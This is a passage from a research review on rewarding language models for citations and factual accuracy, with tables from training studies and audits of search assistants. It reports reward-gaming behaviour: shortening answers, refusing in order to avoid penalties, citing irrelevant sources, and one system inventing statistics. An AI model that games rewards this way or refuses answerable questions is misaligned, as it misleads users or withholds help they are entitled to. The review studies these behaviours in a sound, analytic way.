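Other researchers deliberately train models to copy. Copied text cannot misstate its source in the way that 12 of Huang and colleagues' 19 errors did, and a reader can verify it by searching the source for the words. Pham and colleagues accept that plain support rewards are good enough for applications that call for verbatim quotation.

*Verifiable by Design* trained a model to quote Wikipedia, using a method called Quote-Tuning, and reported better TruthfulQA scores. The model writes several answers to each question without retrieval, and software measures what share of the 25-character strings in each answer also occur in Wikipedia. Training then pairs these answers and teaches the model to prefer the one with the larger share. The two answers in a pair must be within 10% of each other in length, so the model cannot learn to raise that share by writing shorter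 answers.

Retraining raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's quoting score on Natural Questions from 34.9 to 54.5 and hardly changed the average length of its answers. In one example, the original model answered that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards and, in the same sentence, that Bill Russell had won more. The retrained model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six.

| TruthfulQA | True | Informative | True and informative |
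|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54.2% | 92.0% | 46.6% |
| After Quote-Tuning | 61.8% | 89.5% | 51.5% |

About two-thirds of the gain in true answers came from answers that were also informative, so the model had not simply become evasive. The reward measures only copying, yet it improved factuality. It differs from the reward that Pham and colleagues criticise in that answers could not shrink and the developers chose a source that is usually right. However, 25 characters is only four or five words, so a model could still assemble a false sentence from fragments that all occur in Wikipedia. The score also does not distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones, which the researchers list as a limitation.

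Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, went further and trained models to copy from the passages they receive. They had noticed that, of six models in RAGTruth, those that copied more tended to hallucinate less, meaning that they made fewer statements that departed from the passages. They prompted models to write answers consisting mostly of copied text, filtered these with two support checkers and other tests, and trained smaller models to prefer the remaining answers to ordinary ones. The procedure needed only 365 questions.

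The most striking result is on FaithEval, a test whose passages contain deliberate falsehoods. Llama-3-8B scored 92.8% after the training, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method and a published 47.5% for GPT-4o. But the test marks an answer correct if it agrees with the false passage, so GPT-4o may have scored low partly because it gave true answers instead. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from the same test, so about two-thirds of the training material taught the models to agree with false passages.

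The training improved accuracy when the passages were accurate, because answers that agreed with them were also correct. Average accuracy over three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%, and on one of the harder sets Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 91.9%. Long and colleagues examined the models' internal signals and concluded that the training mainly reduced the models' confidence in their own memory, rather than changing how they represented the passages. Such a model would be less likely to contradict a page that dates the first iPhone to 1967. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may reproduce biased or incorrect sources word for word.

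Long and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues. Copying makes an answer as reliable as its source. Rewarding copying is reasonable if someone has vetted the source and something else keeps the answer complete, but a support reward alone does not guarantee either condition.

### Citation rewards for search agents

In all the experiments so far, the model either received a fixed set of passages or had none. A search agent chooses what to read and runs many searches before it answers. Developers usually train such agents on difficult questions with short, known answers, giving a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. An agent can then earn the reward by luck or by a shortcut. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who won a certain prize and was born in the town where a certain architect died. An agent might find a novelist who won the prize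 and guess that name without ever looking up the architect.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, add a citation reward to discourage this. A language model first breaks the question into single clues. When the agent answers, another language model checks three things about each clue: whether the answer names the people or places involved, whether the cited pages support the clue, and whether the clue connects to the final answer through other supported clues. The total reward is:

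$$R = 0.7\,c + 0.3\,c\,\frac{k}{k_{\max}}$$

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *k* is the number of clues that pass all three checks, and *k*_max is the highest such number in the group of attempts. If five clues pass for a correct answer and the highest number in the group is eight, the answer's reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 5/8, or about 0.89. A wrong answer gets no reward, however well the agent cites sources for it.

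The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters using different rewards. The figures are the percentage of correct answers on four tests of search agents.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| With citation reward (weight 0.3) | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Weight raised to 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
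| Without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Citation reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

The citation reward made answers more accurate on all four tests, by 3 to 13 points. These are gains in factuality, since the tests compare each answer with a known one. When well-cited wrong answers also earned points (last row), the whole gain disappeared and accuracy fell slightly below that of the agent with no citation reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that correct answers are rare early in training, so a wrong answer with good citations can score highest in its group, and training then makes it more likely.

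Without the connection check, agents learned to find people or places that fitted a clue but had nothing to do with their answer, which is similar to citing an irrelevant source. Agents can also pad their answers with links, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes another safeguard, a reward in which a language model counts how many known pieces of evidence the citations cover and grades how many of the citations are redundant or irrelevant.

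The citations may not have caused the gain in accuracy. The added citation reward also encourages the agent to work through every clue, which might help even if the agent cited nothing. The researchers did not test a version that drops only the citation requirement. Agents trained with the citation reward searched more as training went on, after an early dip, while those trained with the correctness reward alone searched less and less.

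Three other experiments from 2026 come closer to isolating the citation reward, and they disagree:

- *MCite-RL* (2026) describes a search agent that reads documents as images and points to the place on the page where it found its evidence. Without the rewards for these visual citations, citation precision fell from 36.1% to 20.6% and the accuracy of the answers from 60.0% to 54.2%.
- In *RSAT* (2026), small models answer questions about a table and cite its cells. Without the reward for support, the support score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed from 0.977 to 0.117, and its citations became essentially random. Its answers were about as accurate as before, or slightly better.
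- *REFACT* (2026) tested a reward for tracing each step of a model's reasoning to a source, and found that the effect varied from task to task.

Citation rewards may improve correctness mainly by changing what a model reads. The models in *RSAT* were given the table, and Huang and colleagues' model always had the same five passages. Better citations could not give these models new information, and their answers did not become more accurate. The agents trained by Zhang and colleagues and the one in *MCite-RL* could search for more evidence, and their accuracy improved. However, the studies differ in many other ways, and none trained the same model with and without search.

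## Rewards for true claims without citations

If citation rewards improve correctness mainly by changing what a model reads, developers might do as well by rewarding true claims directly, without citations. The model then answers from memory, and training favors answers that score well on a checker readers never see. A model without passages can't raise its reward by copying them, but it can still easily avoid false claims by making fewer claims.

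### Preference pairs from checked claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models this way without human raters. They had Llama-1-7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split the texts into single claims, which the team scored in one of two ways:

- **Against a reference:** a small fine-tuned model judges whether Wikipedia supports each claim.
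- **By the model's own confidence:** GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model answers it 20 times. If the most common answer comes up 17 times, the claim scores 0.85.

For every two answers to the same prompt, the team marked the one with the higher average score as preferred, then trained models on these pairs. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2-7B.

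| Training | Biographies: correct, incorrect | Medical answers: correct, incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the sample texts | 12.2, 5.2 | 11.8, 6.8 |
| Meta's chat version, trained on raters' preferences | 19.0, 6.4 | 9.6, 5.5 |
| Confidence pairs | 11.3, 2.1 | 11.4, 4.8 |
| Wikipedia pairs | 17.1, 2.0 | 12.5, 3.5 |

Training on the Wikipedia pairs cut the share of incorrect claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with the chat version. The same kind of checker had produced the training pairs and measured these results, so the team also asked people on Prolific to check Llama-1's texts against Wikipedia. These raters judged 85% of the facts in its biographies correct after this training, up from 58% after imitation alone, which shows that the models had learned more than how to score well with the checker.

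The confidence method needs no reference, and in biographies it removed about as many errors as the method that uses one. But it also rewards falsehoods that a model repeats consistently. A model that has learned the superstition about broken mirrors might answer "seven years of bad luck" 20 times out of 20, and the claim would get the highest score.

Training on whole answers also reinforces any false sentences in the preferred answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

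### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Under Tian and colleagues' scheme, a false claim lowers the score. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right still scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination persists partly because developers optimise models for such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gives partial credit at best.

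Their remedy is a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of:

$$E = p - k(1-p)$$

If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% the expected score is +0.2, so the model should answer. For a penalty of *k*, the break-even probability is *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% when *k* is 3.

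Kalai and colleagues would first choose a confidence threshold *t*, then set the penalty for a wrong answer to *t*/(1 − *t*), and state both in the question. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) A model could then adjust its caution to the stated threshold, much as GopherCite's developers could raise or lower the minimum score it needed to answer.

Adding search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some errors arise before any grading, when a model first learns from text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage.

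The incentive follows from arithmetic and is hard to dispute. It is less certain how much of today's hallucination it causes, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading schemes.

### Fewer false claims, and fewer claims

A later experiment did reward abstention during training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model 1 point for a right short answer, 0.1 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for an unreadable one. At these rates a guess pays off whenever its chance of being right exceeds 10%, so the reward for caution is small. It still had a large effect on Qwen3-4B:

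| Short questions | Right | Wrong | Neither (mostly refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before training | 33.7% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA, after | 45.4% | 28.9% | 25.7% |
| SimpleQA, before training | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% |
| SimpleQA, after | 1.8% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell by 37 points, and right answers rose by about a third of that amount. On SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder, the model got slightly fewer right than before, so the whole improvement came from declining to answer.

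A second model, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, learned early in training to decline questions and began to give noticeably more right answers only later. In one test, the team put an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts but none of the test prompts, and the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether.

For long answers, a language model split each response into claims and checked them against documents. When the question was meant to test memory, the model in training never saw those documents. The reward was:

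$$R = f - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{thin}}$$

Here *f* is 1 if every claim passes and 0 if any fails, *p*_format penalises garbled text, and *p*_thin runs from 0 for a rich answer to 1 for a bare one. The last term should discourage very short answers, but it may be too weak. Suppose each claim independently has a 98% chance of passing. A rich answer with 20 claims then passes 67% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.67. A bare answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and loses 0.2 for being bare, for an expected reward of 0.70.

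The trained models did write shorter answers. Multiplying the published number of claims by the share that were correct gives these averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Correct claims per answer, before and after | Incorrect claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (answers from a supplied document) | 7.1, 3.9 | 1.4, 0.3 |
| LongFact (open questions, from memory) | 20.3, 14.3 | 2.3, 0.4 |
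| FActScore (biographies, from memory) | 4.8, 6.1 | 11.8, 1.9 |

On the first two tests, the model dropped about three correct claims for every incorrect one it avoided. That trade may suit some uses, but a reader who wanted a full explanation of a topic would notice the loss. The biographies had more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones, probably because the original biographies were mostly false. MiMo's correct claims per biography, however, fell from 3.8 to 3.1.

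The share of biographies without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but this overstates the improvement. The scoring counts a refusal as correct because it contains no claims, and Qwen3-4B had learned to refuse about 30% of these questions.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers from getting shorter. In one, a language model compared each answer with one from the untrained model and rewarded the more informative answer. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judging model penalized the errors in longer answers. In the other, the reward rose with the number of claims relative to the untrained model. Answers got longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests.

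### Checklists of what an answer should contain

Counting claims rewards a trivial fact as much as a central one. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group replaced the count with a rubric that lists required and optional points for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash drafted the rubrics independently, and a third model merged them. An answer that covers *r* of *r_t* required points scores 0.8 × *r*/*r_t*. Optional points add at most 0.2, and only if the answer covers every required point. If a question has ten required and four optional points, an answer that covers eight required points scores 0.64, and one that covers all ten plus two optional points scores 0.9.

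The combined reward was:

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

*G* is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, *C* is the checklist score, and *P* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's. A sentence is unsupported if the supplied document does not back it or, when no document is supplied, if reliable general knowledge does not, so *G* mixes support with factuality. A complete answer with one unsupported sentence still earns at least 0.4, whereas it would have earned nothing under the 2025 reward.

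| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| *G* only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| *C* only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding only the absence of unsupported sentences nearly doubled the share of clean answers, but the answers left out more of what people had asked for. Rewarding only coverage made answers more complete but reduced the share of clean ones. The combined reward improved both, though for Qwen3-4B the gain in clean answers was less than a third of the gain from the first reward. It worked better with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where clean answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% and the checklist score from 36.4% to 46.1%. Two of the models that prepared the checklists also graded the final answers, which may inflate the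 coverage scores.

Penalising unsupported sentences also affected tasks where truth hardly matters. Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8% with *G* only, but rose to 29.2% with the combined reward.

The clean-answer figures are averages over four tests, which obscures a failure on the most relevant one, writing biographies from memory. On that test, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported sentence fell from about 10% to zero under the combined reward. Wang and colleagues explain that the model lacks the facts and that training on these questions cannot supply them. The earlier experiment had taught the model to decline some biographies. The newer one had no separate reward for abstaining, which may explain the difference.

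### Counting names that occur together

Checking every sentence with a language model is slow. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, replaced the checker with a count. Their method, CorVer, works in three steps:

1. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence in the model's reasoning and answer.
2. An index of Wikipedia returns the number of places where the two occur close together.
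3. The sentence earns −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, nothing if it is 5 to 19, and +0.1 if it is 20 or more.

A separate reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one.

Co-occurrence is a crude sign of truth because it doesn't capture how the subject and object are related. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false (she was born in Warsaw), but it would probably receive the full bonus because her name and the city often appear together. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 81% of those with counts of at least 20 were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero.

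Even so, the method made six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters more accurate on all five sets of questions they answered from memory, including TruthfulQA. Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7% with both signals, but only to about 32.5% with either the final-answer reward or the counts alone. Training the two smaller Qwen models took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes, compared with about 10 hours for the most accurate rival method.

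These are gains in right answers, which don't necessarily mean fewer false ones. CorVer penalises a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, so it creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. If a model turns ten refusals into three right answers and seven wrong ones, its accuracy and its number of wrong answers both rise. Fan and colleagues checked the reasoning of one model separately, and the share of its claims that were supported rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%.

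### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer once and without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it fails to get right. Wang and colleagues used the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

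In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

A model can have a low rate while answering few questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In early September, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

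The company's overall score therefore also counts right answers. For the two Gemini models, it matches the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, within rounding, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The same formula gives an estimate of the percentage of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5. The last column shows what the scores would be with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Published score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
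|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 would come first with no penalty and last by a wide margin with a penalty of 3. Someone who can easily check an answer might prefer the model that gets 65% right, but someone who can't would be better off with either Gemini model.

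*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that a model's caution can vary independently of its knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama gave false answers to 30.0% of the questions and Gemma to 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

The hallucination rate also leaves out much of ordinary use. Models in this test can't search, though many products do, and short factual questions leave little room for the small false details found in long answers. Each model's rate is also based on a different set of questions, those it failed. A stronger model probably fails on harder questions, where it may also be harder to recognise that it lacks the answer.

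Developers can reduce guessing without giving up right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on these questions and 5% on not guessing. Kalai and colleagues wanted a similar change to the prominent rankings, instead of more specialised tests of hallucination.

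### Are citations needed for the gain?

Models can become more truthful without citing anything. Tian and colleagues more than halved the share of false claims in biographies that cited no sources. Huang and colleagues' citation training greatly improved how well sources supported the answers to specialist questions, but barely changed the share of claims that were factual. The tasks and starting points differ too much for a fair comparison, but rewarding true claims directly seems at least as promising a way to make answers truer as training models to cite sources.

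Most of these methods used sources only during training, when they checked claims against Wikipedia, hidden documents or known answers. Only Tian and colleagues' confidence method used no sources, and it improved medical answers less than the Wikipedia pairs did. Checking claims against outside information appears to matter more than whether the model displays its evidence.

This kind of training is much weaker at supplying facts a model never learned. Qwen3-4B answered no more SimpleQA questions correctly after learning to decline, whereas browsing in WebGPT helped GPT-3 answer more TriviaQA questions. But a system can retrieve pages without citing them, so that gain may not come from citing. None of these studies trained the same model with the same checker both with and without citations, so the separate effect of citing remains unmeasured.

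After training on the Wikipedia pairs, Llama-2 wrote biographies that averaged 17 correct claims and two incorrect ones. Because the biographies cite no sources, nothing in the text helps readers find the errors.

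## Audits of public search and research assistants

Most search assistants now include links in their answers, so outsiders can check the sources without knowing how the developer trained the model. Auditors ask the system questions, open the cited pages and judge whether the pages support the claims. Pass rates in published audits range from 7% to 94%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

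### The baseline from 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four early services: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), with uncited sentences counted as failures. Of the citations given, 74.5% supported their sentence (citation precision, also called citation accuracy).

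Services with more precise citations tended to be rated less useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that some services copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which keeps citations accurate but often fails to answer the question. A correlation across four services is weak evidence, but it fits Pham and colleagues' later finding that rewarding support led to copying.

### Fourteen models in one research agent

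Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) compared 14 newer models in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They ran every model inside their own research agent, with the same instructions about searching and citing, so the results describe the models and not products such as ChatGPT. The paper lists 130 questions from two collections, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp.

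Software paired each sentence with its link, downloaded the page, and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
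| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. GPT-5.4's links almost always lead to a page on the right topic, but about half the time the page does not support the claim. Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 52%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

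The scoring rules may make all the models look worse than they are. If a passage ends with a link, the software applies that link to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a model writes three sentences about Saturn's moons and puts one link after the third, and the linked page supports only that sentence. The software scores one success and two failures, but a reader who took the link to cover only the last sentence would see no error. The rule penalizes models that cite once per paragraph more than those that cite every sentence, so it could also affect the ranking.

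Long pages may also have caused errors. The judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page, perhaps 800 words, when deciding whether it was on topic. The paper gives no limit for the fact check, but if the same limit applied, the judge would have marked claims as unsupported whenever the evidence came later in the page. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but published no agreement rate.

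The number of questions is also uncertain, and each model may have answered far fewer than the 130 the paper implies. Success rates (the share of questions for which a model produced a cited report) include 83.3% and 96.7%, which match 25 and 29 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All the other rates also fit a total of 30.

### More searching, weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

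| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. At every depth, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. The team attributes the drop to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages mixes up which information came from which page.

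That is plausible, but the experiment didn't hold the reports constant. A model that has made two searches probably writes a short report that stays close to a couple of pages. After 150 searches, it may write a longer report with more summarising sentences, and more of them would then fail the rule about uncited sentences.

The paper gives no sample sizes for this test. Claude's scores at ten tool calls, 92.3% for working links and 74.4% for support, match 36 and 29 out of 39. If the samples were that small, a ten-point gap between two rows could easily be chance. The overall decline is probably not chance, because it appears in nearly every row for both models.

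This is also a decline in support, and the answers may be no less true than before. BrowseComp's questions have known answers, but the paper doesn't report how many the models got right. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with a citation reward came to search more and answer more questions correctly. An agent could find more right answers by searching longer while getting worse at identifying where each fact came from.

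### Public products on debate questions

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested the public products, using scripts that operated each website through a browser. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine systems. A language model compared every statement in an answer with every source that the system had listed, whether or not the statement cited it. The results for the research modes, and for GPT-5's ordinary web search, were:

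| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements with no supporting source | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79% | 13% | 55% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50% | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31% | 59% | 70% |

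Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so at 58% accuracy, three or four citations per report were accurate. Yet the judge considered roughly seven statements per report relevant to the question, and found support for only 2.5% of those. Nearly all the accurate citations must belong to statements it considered irrelevant, which would be strange in a research report. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but its table gives 50.3%. On 100 test cases, the judge's verdicts on support had only a moderate correlation (0.62) with people's.

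The last column covers 168 questions on disputed subjects and doesn't depend on those verdicts. Many of the questions have loaded wording, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. In every research mode, more than half of the answers failed this easy test. When the team asked GPT-5 about the same debate from both directions, it agreed with the slant of the question each time.

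Nakano and colleagues expected this kind of cherry-picking. Checking whether the cited sources support the claims cannot detect it. But the question's wording is also partly responsible, because a person asked why something cannot work will often just list the reasons.

### Tracing an error to its origin

Many research assistants consist of several models that pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone and trace errors back through it:

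1. They find a sentence in the final report that needs a source and lacks one that supports it.
2. They compare the sentence with everything the orchestrator received. If its notes don't support the sentence, or if it dropped a citation, the error began there.
3. If the sentence matches the notes and their citations, they repeat the test on the component that wrote the notes, until they find the error or reach a web page.

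An audit of three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench found citation recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

About 85% of AI-Q's errors began with the orchestrator, and 70% of those were missing or incomplete citations for claims that were in its notes. Much of the shortfall in AI-Q's score therefore came from poor referencing rather than invention. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader cannot open. TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, made more serious errors. Hallucinations made up 95% of them, and it repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited pages that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of overall quality.

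The automatic verdicts exactly matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences, so the shares are approximate.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator original snippets from web pages in place of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without citations. On 50 tasks, each fix raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. Citation precision rose from 88% to 94% with the snippets and to 91% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so chance may explain some of the gain in recall.

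### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, short generated answers with links, above its ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews and split them into small claims. A language model compared 98,020 claims with the text of the cited pages. They report that about one in nine claims lacked support.

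The audit found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. Of all claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, at least one page contradicted another 2.7%, and the pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. In validation, people agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 verdicts.

The 11% may be too high, because the software didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as errors if the cited page had changed before the researchers downloaded it. On the other hand, a claim counted as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. The typical overview cited eight pages, so a reader might have to open several to find the support.

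The company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, checking both whether the answers were true and whether the linked pages supported them. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews answered 85% of questions correctly with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not confirm rose from 37% to 56%. Correct answers that a reader could confirm from the links therefore fell from about 54% of all answers to 40%.

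According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that the question set, which OpenAI developed, contains errors. Such errors could distort the accuracy figures. Oumi also used its own support checker, HallOumi, which can be too strict. Neither problem obviously explains why support would fall between two versions of the same product.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the same checker, HallOumi, in September 2026 on 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a collection with grading criteria written by physicians. HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. People were more lenient, and after correcting for this the researchers estimate that 56.7% had support, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

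Overviews with better support were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

The accuracy score measures completeness as well as truth, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that support has little to do with truth. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted and 11% were for stating something wrong. Both automatic graders also make mistakes, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Even so, a reader could not have used the support score to pick out the better medical answers.

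The errors were sometimes serious. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews contained at least one such claim.

### Why the figures differ so much

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supplied tasks for several of these audits and has its own citation test. That test found citation accuracy of 78 to 94%, the highest range of all, but it counted only statements with a link.

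| Audit | What had to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Each statement with a link | 78–94% |
| Xu and colleagues | Each small claim, against all pages the overview cited | 89% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each pair of sentence and link, with links applied backwards | 39–77% (leading models) |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Each citation | 31–79% (systems in the table above) |
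| Agnoli and colleagues | Each statement with a citation | 47%, or 57% corrected |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Each sentence that needed a source, cited or not | 7–59% |

The way an audit treats uncited sentences can change its results substantially. In 50 AI-Q reports, before any repairs, 88% of the citations passed, but only 65% of the sentences that needed support had it.

The pass rate also depends on the size of the unit being checked. If each small claim has an 89% chance of passing, independently of the others, all four claims in a sentence would pass 63% of the time (0.89⁴). All 13 claims in an answer, about the average for an AI Overview, would pass only 22% of the time. Xu and colleagues found no unsupported claims in 42% of the overviews they checked, a higher share than 22% because unsupported claims cluster in some answers.

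Researchers sometimes confuse the share of responses that aren't fully supported with the share of statements that lack support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50 to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Xu and colleagues cite the 50 to 90% range as a share of statements, which makes the models seem much worse.

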